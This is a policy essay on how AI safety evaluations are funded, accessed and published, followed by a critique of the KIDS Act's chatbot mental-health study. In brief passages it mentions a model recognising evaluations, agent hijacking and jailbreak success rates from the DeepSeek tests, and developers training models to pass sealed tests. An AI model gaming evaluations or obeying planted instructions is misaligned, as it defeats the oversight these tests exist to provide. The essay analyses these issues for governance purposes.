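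The plan should include such a measurement and say what the testers will do if the model recognises too many of the tests. They could give no verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. But if a law lets a company release a model whenever the testers reach no verdict, the company will have little reason to help make the tests more realistic.

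## Who pays for, permits and publishes safety evaluations

The terms on which testers get access to a model determine whether they can seal their questions, log every run and decline to give a verdict. Those terms are usually private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who give outsiders non-public access mostly do so through individually negotiated contracts. Developers can also substantially influence when a test happens, what it covers and what the testers publish. Most outside testers avoid such contracts by using public information and publicly available products. They keep their freedom, but they can't test a model before release or find out whether the company softened or withheld its own bad results.

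### The terms evaluators accept

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access before release | Who can hold back findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | The developer, by agreement | The institute, which publishes a selection |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The US government | The developer, by agreement | The centre and the officials above it |
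| Non-profit evaluator, such as METR | Mostly donors | The developer, under a confidentiality agreement | The developer, if the agreement lets it |
| Paid contractor | The developer | The developer, by contract | The developer, if the contract lets it |

The UK institute said in February 2024 that it would publish some of its results but withhold anything proprietary or sensitive for national security, and that developers would remain responsible for deciding what to release. CAISI, part of NIST, also relies on agreements with companies, which it expanded in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

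METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and usage credits. It may still have to accept the companies' terms. When METR reported on OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because the company had shared sensitive information. That information probably improved the evaluation, but in return OpenAI got a veto over the text. METR said no other report on its website had required such approval.

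Contractors depend on developers for both access and income. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it pays outside assessors in money or free usage and reviews what they publish for confidentiality and accuracy. It also said that no payment depends on the results, but OpenAI still decides whom to hire next.

Control over access probably gives developers more influence over safety evaluations than money does. A foundation or a government can pay for an evaluation instead, but only the developer can supply its unreleased model.

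### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A dispute over a mathematics test shows what a developer can gain by paying for an evaluation. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected from mathematicians. Earlier models had solved fewer than 2% of them, but in December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a new model, o3, that solved just over 25%.

OpenAI had funded the FrontierMath benchmark, and its contract kept Epoch from disclosing this until the day of the demonstration, according to Fortune (2025). The funding got wide attention only after an Epoch contractor complained in an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. According to the post, as summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of the mathematicians thought only Epoch would use their work. They had signed agreements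 to keep the problems secret, but nobody had told them about the sponsor.

OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to train models on them. Epoch also had a holdout set of problems that OpenAI had never seen, which it could use to check the company's scores.

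A company that promises not to train on the problems could still test several versions of a model on them and announce only the best score. A holdout set would catch a large distortion more easily than a small one. Suppose the set has 50 problems, and a model scores 25% on the problems its developer has seen but would solve only 20% of new ones. The model would solve about 10 of the 50, compared with 12 or 13 if there were no distortion, but chance alone often changes such a count by three.

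The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it, which shows how much a score can depend on who runs the test. OpenAI didn't necessarily break its promise, because the released model differed from the one in the demonstration, OpenAI had probably let the earlier model use more computing power, and Epoch used a somewhat different set of problems.

In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to make both public from the outset. Mathematicians can then decline to contribute, and readers can discount the scores. Disclosure doesn't stop a sponsor from seeing the questions, and OpenAI had already commissioned a harder set.

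FrontierMath measures ability, so its sponsor wanted a high score. In a test of whether a model will help someone build a weapon, the developer wants the model to refuse. A developer that had the questions in advance could train the model to refuse those requests and few others. This is another reason to keep the questions sealed until the test. The contract should state any limits on their later use.

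### The US government and DeepSeek

Governments also have stakes in AI companies. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares the DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 sets of tests, some public and some that CAISI built with universities and other agencies.

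| What CAISI tested | Finding | A limit on the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model | It says little about the other American models |
| Cost of similar performance | One American model cost 35% less on average | CAISI compared one American model, not the typical one |
| Hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions for an AI agent | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely to obey | A ratio doesn't show how often either kind of model obeyed |
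| Jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of malicious requests, American models 8% | The figures are for one common technique |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many | It has no equivalent for American political narratives |

The security findings are hard to dismiss because CAISI used DeepSeek's most secure model for both security comparisons, a choice that favoured DeepSeek, and the gap between 94% and 8% is far too large for small changes in the set-up to explain. But Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines rather than through DeepSeek's service. Most of the American models are available only through their makers' services, which may add filters of their own, and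 these filters could explain part of the gap. The comparison is fair for a business choosing between downloading DeepSeek and paying OpenAI, but it is less useful for judging which company trained its model more carefully.

The official summary went beyond what the tests showed. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A jailbreaking test cannot show that a firm would be foolish to use a Chinese model to sort invoices, for example. Lutnick's department both runs CAISI and promotes American industry.

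In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford objects that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or malicious code, although people online had reacted as if it did. He develops open AI models, so he has an interest in their reputation. He is right about the evidence, but NIST's summary doesn't mention backdoors, so his objection applies better to Lutnick's remarks and the public reaction than to the testing.

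Later evaluations suggest that CAISI's staff report what they find. In May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's new V4 model was about eight months behind the best American models, but found it more cost-efficient than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. NIST says the testers used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of its published scores to check that they had set the model up correctly. They also reported on propaganda in more detail when they tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from another Chinese company, giving separate figures for each language rather than a single ratio. According to NIST, its answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

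The administration mainly influenced what CAISI tested and how officials presented the results. An order to publish evaluations of Chinese models will produce a public record of those models' faults, even if every test is fair. Differences in access add to the imbalance. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI can test them and publish its findings without permission, but it needs an American company's agreement to test an unreleased model.

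### When the tester also controls release

In June 2026 the US government began to combine testing with decisions about which models companies could release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order states that it creates no power to require a licence. It requires officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not require a public report.

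A week later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company's Fable and Mythos models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions concern about technologies essential to national security and a disagreement over a possible way to bypass the model's safeguards. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice the public lost access until 1 July.

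OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 two weeks after the controls, but only to a small group of partners. The company said the government had requested the limit. The administration reportedly approved a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls were an implicit threat to every other developer, so the programme is voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the other side of politics, reaches a similar conclusion. Neither cites a direct threat to OpenAI. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best products, so it would have been reckless to treat the request as optional.

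The Center for American Progress, a liberal group that strongly opposes the president, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Outsiders can't tell whether it was. The Defense Department had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February, so critics can suspect retaliation, and the government can't easily rebut them without showing what its tests found.

A government that both approves and tests AI models also has a stake in the test results. Suppose officials approve a model, and a month later their testers find that it can break into a bank's computers. Publishing that finding would show that the officials had made a mistake. Officials would also be embarrassed if they withdrew a model and testers then found it no more dangerous than its rivals. In both cases, the testers' superiors would have a reason to suppress the result.

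CAISI is moving closer to the officials it answers to. One director reportedly lost the job after four days in spring 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The government has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and planned in October to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. That may be true, and people deciding how to handle a dangerous model need to hear from testers quickly. By contrast, the Dutch justice ministry moved its researchers into a separate building after its research scandal.

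#### A framework nobody can read

The administration completed the detailed rules for early access by 1 August but did not publish them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that companies can submit closed models for review under agreed security terms, and that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says the secrecy leaves it unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. The last point matters to the UK institute, which depends on American developers for early access to many of the models it tests.

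Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the government still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government listed 30 withheld records totaling 60 pages, including the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*).

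The government cited exemptions for the framework that cover classified information, material that other laws protect, and internal deliberations. The deliberations exemption is the least convincing, because US courts have generally not let agencies use it to hide rules they have adopted. Classification may be a stronger ground if the document reveals what the NSA can detect. But the request also covered the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the scheme, and it is difficult to see how knowing which statute authorizes the scheme would help an attacker.

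#### What CAISI still publishes

The pause on CAISI's reports didn't apply to all of them. NIST lists assessments of two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, both released after the June order. Apart from a joint exercise with the UK institute, the models named in its news list since June are Chinese. The NIST report on GLM-5.2 is 21 pages long and covers cyber abilities and safeguards, the subjects on which the order emphasises confidentiality.

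There is a plausible reason for this difference. Anyone can already test a model that is free to download, so publishing its weaknesses adds little danger. A report on an unreleased American model could expose flaws that its maker hasn't fixed and break the confidentiality agreement that gave CAISI access. Still, the public learns far more about the faults of Chinese models than of American ones. Senator Budd, a Republican ally of the administration, praised CAISI's work on DeepSeek but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible, because outside researchers and developers build on that work (Budd, 2026).

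### Audits by private firms

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that private auditors examine AI developers somewhat as accountants examine a company's books. The auditors would interview staff and see confidential material, such as training processes and records of safety decisions. They would examine how the company protects its systems as well as the models themselves, and would consider social harms such as addiction and self-harm along with misuse and malfunction.

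Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, with auditors taking less on trust at each higher level. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, for advanced AI in general. The second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access to confidential information and less reliance on what the company says. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company at the fourth level, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

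Their main rules for keeping auditors independent are:

- auditors disclose their financial relationships;
- standard terms of engagement prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor;
- people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction, observe a cooling-off period;
- auditors choose their own measures and can widen the audit if they find a problem;
- companies can correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

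The disclosure rule would have made the FrontierMath arrangement public from the start. Standard terms could do more. Today, an evaluator that refuses to give a company a veto risks losing the work to one that agrees. If every evaluator had to use the same contract, the company couldn't bargain for weaker terms.

Under these rules, the company being audited would still usually pay for the audit, which is the most obvious conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives. One would be to charge developers a fee and let a body like the Health Effects Institute assign the auditors. They also want certification for auditors and a body to supervise them, modelled on the one Congress created after the auditors of Enron, an energy company, approved its misleading accounts. That precedent is a little discouraging, because stricter supervision came only after a huge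 fraud.

Publication is another weak point, because the public might see only a summary or redacted version, while the company's board, its executives and sometimes a regulator would get the full report. As with any commissioned study, the auditors should write the public version themselves. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could gain business from the scheme. That doesn't make the rules worse, but the group that sets standards for auditors should include people who will never sell audits.

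### What the law requires

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and disclose how much they used outside evaluators. It doesn't require them to use any, so a developer could comply by reporting that it used none. An earlier California bill would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

OpenAI has proposed that Congress turn laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into federal law and then prevent states from making their own rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI also wants a stronger CAISI. A single national rule would be simpler to follow, but if Congress copied California's approach to outside evaluators, no state could later require an independent test.

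The European Union goes further. Companies that sign its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. A company is exempt if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. But under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

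| Route to a test | Can the developer refuse? | What refusing costs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a government institute | Yes, on paper | Little in Britain; perhaps a blocked release in the United States |
| Private audit, as Brundage and colleagues propose | Yes, unless a law or contract requires one | Possibly insurance cover or government contracts |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Having to disclose that it used no outside evaluator |
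| EU code of practice | Yes, by not signing or by using an exception | Closer attention from the regulator |
| European Commission's own evaluation | Not lawfully | A fine |
| Tests of a released open model | No | Nothing, because testers need no consent |

Of the ways to get access to a closed model, only the Commission's power clearly applies when the developer refuses, and the Commission uses it case by case. The Commission would also be both tester and regulator, the same combination that causes problems in Washington. Appointing outside experts for each evaluation would help, provided they can publish their findings even when the Commission disagrees.

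### Which findings should stay secret

Some secrecy is necessary, and a test of a model's hacking ability needs more of it than a study of loneliness does. A government can reasonably withhold attacks that still work, test questions it has not yet used, and the exact score at which it treats a model as dangerous. A developer who knew that score could train a model to score just below it.

None of this justifies hiding that a test took place, who ran it, what general kind of danger it covered or whether the model passed. Nor does it justify secret rules about who decides. When a government restricts a model, it could publish the decision and its broad reason on the same day, and give the full results to a court or a legislative committee with security clearance. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure and judicial review for any such restriction. A judge who could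 read the classified test results could check whether they supported the decision without revealing how to repeat the attack.

NIST's unpublished red-teaming study became known only because people spoke to journalists. If testers had to register each evaluation when it began and file the full report with a committee when it ended, legislators would at least know which results to ask for, even when officials kept quiet about a model they had approved.

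## A worked example: the proposed US study of chatbots and children's mental health

The KIDS Act (H.R. 7757), a package of online safety bills for children, orders a federal study of chatbots and mental health. The House of Representatives passed it by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June 2026 (Zweifel-Keegan, *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act*). House leaders used a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority and bars floor amendments, so members could not improve the study provisions during the debate.

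In early August the bill was waiting in the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) lists the likely disputes, such as whether platforms should have a legal duty of care towards children and how far states may go beyond federal law. None of them concerns the study, so senators could improve it without reopening an argument. They could also drop it from a new package with little notice. On 5 August a Senate committee approved its own Kids Online Safety Act, which differs from the House's version (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026), and the White House was reportedly working on another package with Senator Marsha Blackburn (Tech Policy Press, *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*).

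### What the House passed

The study takes up three short sections of the bill, which the Congressional Record (2026) prints in full:

- Section 517 requires the health secretary, acting through the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), to conduct a "4-year longitudinal study" of the risks and benefits of chatbots for minors' mental health. A longitudinal study follows the same people over time.
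- Section 518 requires them to consult the director of the National Institute of Mental Health, pediatric mental health experts, technologists, ethicists and educators.
- Section 519 requires a report to three congressional committees within four years of the bill becoming law, with any related recommendations.

The committee's text of 3 March, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7757* (2026), requires the same study. Between March and June, the drafters changed these sections only by replacing the names of two committees with a defined term.

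In both versions of the bill, the secretary acts through the NIH director, which means NIH has to run the study. The Congressional Research Service describes the secretary as acting "in consultation with" the director, but that isn't the bill's wording. A secretary who only had to consult the director could ask for an opinion and then give the study to a political office. Requiring NIH to run the study is a modest protection, because the president appoints both officials and the director answers to the secretary.

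### The clause, stage by stage

#### The question

Unlike Virginia's order for a study of AI verification, Section 517 covers benefits as well as risks. It lists seven topics without ranking them: loneliness, anxiety, social skill building, social isolation, depression, self-harm and suicidal thoughts. With so many outcomes, a secretary could well find a result to quote whether they favor or oppose chatbots. Even if chatbots had no effect, testing seven outcomes would carry up to a 30% chance of at least one false positive, or up to 76% with a separate test in each of four years.

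The section doesn't mention the design of chatbots, so NIH could limit its study to which teenagers are vulnerable. The bill also defines a minor as someone under 17, so a 14-year-old who joined at the start would stop counting as a minor before the four years were over.

#### The timetable

A four-year study due in four years leaves no time for design, recruitment or analysis. The bill makes this worse because the study sections don't specify an effective date, so by default they take effect a year after enactment. The omission may be an oversight, since another section in the same part of the bill requires the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to begin a review within six months.

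Suppose the bill became law on 1 January 2027. NIH's duty would begin in January 2028, and the report would be due in January 2031. If design and recruitment took a year and analysis took six months, the researchers could follow children for only 18 months. Four years of follow-up would end in January 2033, two years after the deadline. NIH could start planning before it had to, but the three sections provide no money. The most likely result is a shorter study that officials still describe as a four-year study.

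The delay would also deprive the researchers of their best comparison, because nobody would have measured how children were doing before the bill's rules for chatbots took effect. Those rules, such as a reminder to take a break after three hours of continuous use, would start on the same day as the duty to study them.

#### The researchers and their advisers

NIH could use its own scientists or fund outside teams. It normally has outside scientists review grant applications, which makes it harder for an official to pick a favourite, but the bill doesn't require such a review for this study.

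The list of people to consult does not include parents, teenagers, statisticians or AI companies, although other studies in the same part of the bill require the FTC to consult industry. Leaving out companies is sensible if it keeps them away from the design, but they could still comment in writing. A bigger weakness is that nobody has to publish the advice or respond to it. A secretary could comply fully by consulting one sympathetic person in each category.

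#### The plan

No provision requires a registered plan or an outside review of the design. Suppose NIH surveyed 500 teenagers and compared the 250 heaviest users of chatbots with the rest. If 20% of the lighter users and 25% of the heavier ones had suicidal thoughts, the study would have only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. It would need about 1,100 teenagers in each group for an 80% chance. Either study would satisfy section 517, and an official who wanted to avoid a clear answer would choose the smaller one.

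Section 502 exempts this part of the bill from the Paperwork Reduction Act, which normally requires a federal agency to hold two rounds of public comment and get approval from the White House budget office before asking ten or more people the same questions. The exemption would save months and prevent the White House from altering the questionnaire, but the public would also lose an early look at the planned questions. It may change little for this study, because a 2016 law already exempts voluntary data collection in NIH research.

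#### The data

The study sections give researchers no right to company records. Under section 703(3), nothing in the bill may be read as requiring anyone to disclose a minor's messages, search history or other communications data. This protects children's privacy, but a company could cite it to refuse researchers a teenager's conversations, even if the teenager had agreed to share them.

The bill would also ban social media platforms from doing product research on users they know to be minors, except for work on safety, privacy or legal compliance. Most standalone chatbots fall outside this ban because they don't mainly host users' posts. A chatbot inside a social media app might be covered, and its owner would then have fewer experiments to share.

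#### The release

Section 519 does not require publication of the chatbot study, though the drafters did require it for another report. Section 514 orders a report on the sale of fentanyl through social media and requires the FTC to post it on its website.

A general law from 2022 partly fills the gap by requiring agencies to send reports ordered by Congress to the Government Publishing Office, which posts them online. The public should therefore see the final report some weeks after the committees do. But the law applies only once the department has submitted a report, so it doesn't stop officials from rewriting the summary or holding back a draft. It also doesn't cover the data.

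The people who would write the report and those who would receive it may want different answers. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that would receive it, spoke of "dangerous AI chatbots" in the debate. The department that would produce it belongs to an administration that has opposed many state AI laws.

### The Senate's rival study

The CHATBOT Act (S. 4407), which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced with two colleagues in April 2026, would require a different study. The comparison below uses the bill as introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Children's Health, Advancement, Trust, Boundaries, and Oversight in Technology Act* (2026).

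| | KIDS Act | CHATBOT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the study | The health secretary, through the NIH director | The director of the National Science Foundation, who may commission it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits for mental health | Effects on relationships and social needs |
| Age group | Under 17 | Under 18 |
| Design of chatbots | Not mentioned | One of three topics |
| Methods | Four-year longitudinal study | Existing research and expert advice, with new data "where feasible" |
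| Report due | Four years after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Right to company data, registered plan or publication clause | None | None |

The dates in the CHATBOT Act contradict each other. The foundation has two years to conduct the study but must report its findings after one year, when the act also takes effect. In one year it could do little more than review existing research, and the review would reflect any bias in what others had chosen to fund and publish.

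One of its three topics is how common "sycophantic or excessively affirming behavior" is and how it affects children. The word "excessively" assumes part of the answer, since researchers would have to decide how much agreement is too much before they could count it. They could instead measure how often chatbots agree with young users and whether this helps or harms them. The topic is still a good one, because companies can change how much their chatbots flatter users, and the KIDS Act would let researchers ignore flattery.

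The CHATBOT Act could also destroy evidence, because companies would have to close the accounts of young users who lacked the required parental approval and delete their personal data. Families would have 90 days to request a copy, so researchers who wanted those conversations would need to ask families quickly to donate them.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 5 August with a substitute text and two further amendments, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. Those changes may have altered the study. If both bills became law, the simplest course would be to use the foundation's report as a review of existing evidence and let NIH collect new data on the questions the report left open.

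### Provisions that would add the safeguards

Congress could add the following to sections 517 to 519. The wording is plain English, which legislative lawyers would have to tighten.

1. These sections take effect on enactment. The researchers must complete a first survey before the chatbot rules in this Act take effect, publish interim results after three years and deliver the final report within six.
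2. The study must examine particular design features, and heavy users as well as the average. Researchers must follow everyone who joins as a minor until the study ends, whatever age they reach.
3. The NIH director must choose researchers from outside the department by open competition. The National Academies must appoint five reviewers, including some who expect to find harm and some who don't. Researchers and reviewers must publish their company ties from the past five years.
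4. Before receiving any data, the researchers must publish a full plan. It must name no more than three main outcomes and state the smallest effect the study could reliably detect. The reviewers must approve the plan and any later change, and the final report must list every departure from it.
5. Companies that offer chatbots to minors must supply the records listed in the approved plan within 60 days, with a dated log of changes to their products. Researchers may read a participant's conversations only with that participant's agreement, and a parent's where an ethics board requires it. An independent host must hold the records. Section 703(3) does not limit this duty.
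6. The director must fund a trial of whether design features make teenagers lonelier. Two teams with conflicting published findings must design it together, under an arbiter whom the National Academies appoint.
7. The researchers must write the report and its summary, and send both to the department and the Government Publishing Office on the same day. The office must publish them 30 days later. The department may attach comments but may not change or delay the text. An ethics board may remove details that would identify a participant.
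8. Congress provides the full cost at the start. The department may end the study early only for fraud, danger to participants or failure to do the work.

The first survey in provision 1 would have to be done quickly. Australia had a year between passing its social media age limit and applying it, and its baseline survey still ran slightly late. If NIH couldn't get the full plan approved in time, it could register a short plan for the first survey alone.

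Provision 5 would meet the most resistance. Companies might challenge it in court, perhaps arguing that it compels them to speak. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts apply tests of varying strictness to disclosure requirements. Giving records to researchers in confidence is less intrusive than publishing them, but a lawsuit could still outlast the study. The FTC could offer a second route to the records. It has tended to send its study orders to fewer than ten companies, which avoids the Paperwork Reduction Act's approval process. If Congress put a data clause in the part of the bill exempt from that process, the FTC could also question the makers of dozens of small companion apps.

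Provision 7 sends the report through the Government Publishing Office, which belongs to Congress, so that publication would not depend on anyone in the department taking action.

| Stage | Gap in the KIDS Act | Safeguard | Cost | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | No ranking of outcomes, nothing on design | Provision 2 | A larger sample, to include enough heavy users | Congress still chooses the subject |
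| Timetable | Four years of study due in four years or less | Provision 1 | Two more years before the final report | Products may change before the study ends |
| Researchers | No rule on who does the work | Provision 3 | A few months and modest fees | NIH still makes the final choice |
| Plan | No registration or outside review | Provision 4 | Six to eight weeks and reviewers' fees | Assumptions that all the reviewers share |
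| Data | No right to records, and section 703(3) | Provision 5 | A secure system and probably lawsuits | Harms that companies never recorded |
| Cause and effect | A longitudinal study can't easily separate them | Provision 6 | A second study, probably costing millions of dollars | Harms too rare for a trial to detect |
| Release | No publication clause and no limit on editing | Provision 7 | Almost nothing | Officials can still choose what to emphasise in public |
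| Money | None provided | Provision 8 | The full budget in the first year | A later Congress could repeal it |

### If Congress accepts only two or three

Congress needs to correct the dates whatever else it does, because no safeguard can make up for a lack of time to plan the study or analyze its data. After that, the most valuable additions are the reviewed plan and automatic release.

The reviewed plan comes first because governments seem to influence research most when they set its questions and design. Reviewers could reject the survey of 500 teenagers before anyone spent money on it. They could also object to a sample drawn entirely from psychiatric clinics, which would suit an official who wanted alarming results. The plan would also provide some of the same protection as the other safeguards, since reviewers could insist on named outcomes and a test of design features even if Congress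 left out provision 2.

Automatic release costs the least, and without it the department could suppress even an excellent study. It should also be the easiest to agree on. If the bill passed in 2027, the report would come out under either timetable after a new president takes office in January 2029. Neither party can know whether the officials who receive the draft will want it to show harm or reassuring results, so both have a reason to stop those officials from rewriting it.

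Requiring companies to share data should be the third priority. It would probably improve the findings more than automatic release would, and it ranks lower only because Congress is less likely to pass it and companies are more likely to delay it. A study with a sound plan and guaranteed publication would still be worth having if it used only surveys and donated conversations, provided the report listed the companies that had refused to help.

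Having outsiders select the researchers matters less here than at most agencies, because NIH already uses peer review. The jointly designed trial can wait until the first results show which disagreement most needs settling. If provision 5 failed, Congress could still add a sentence requiring the FTC to share what it had already collected from chatbot companies.
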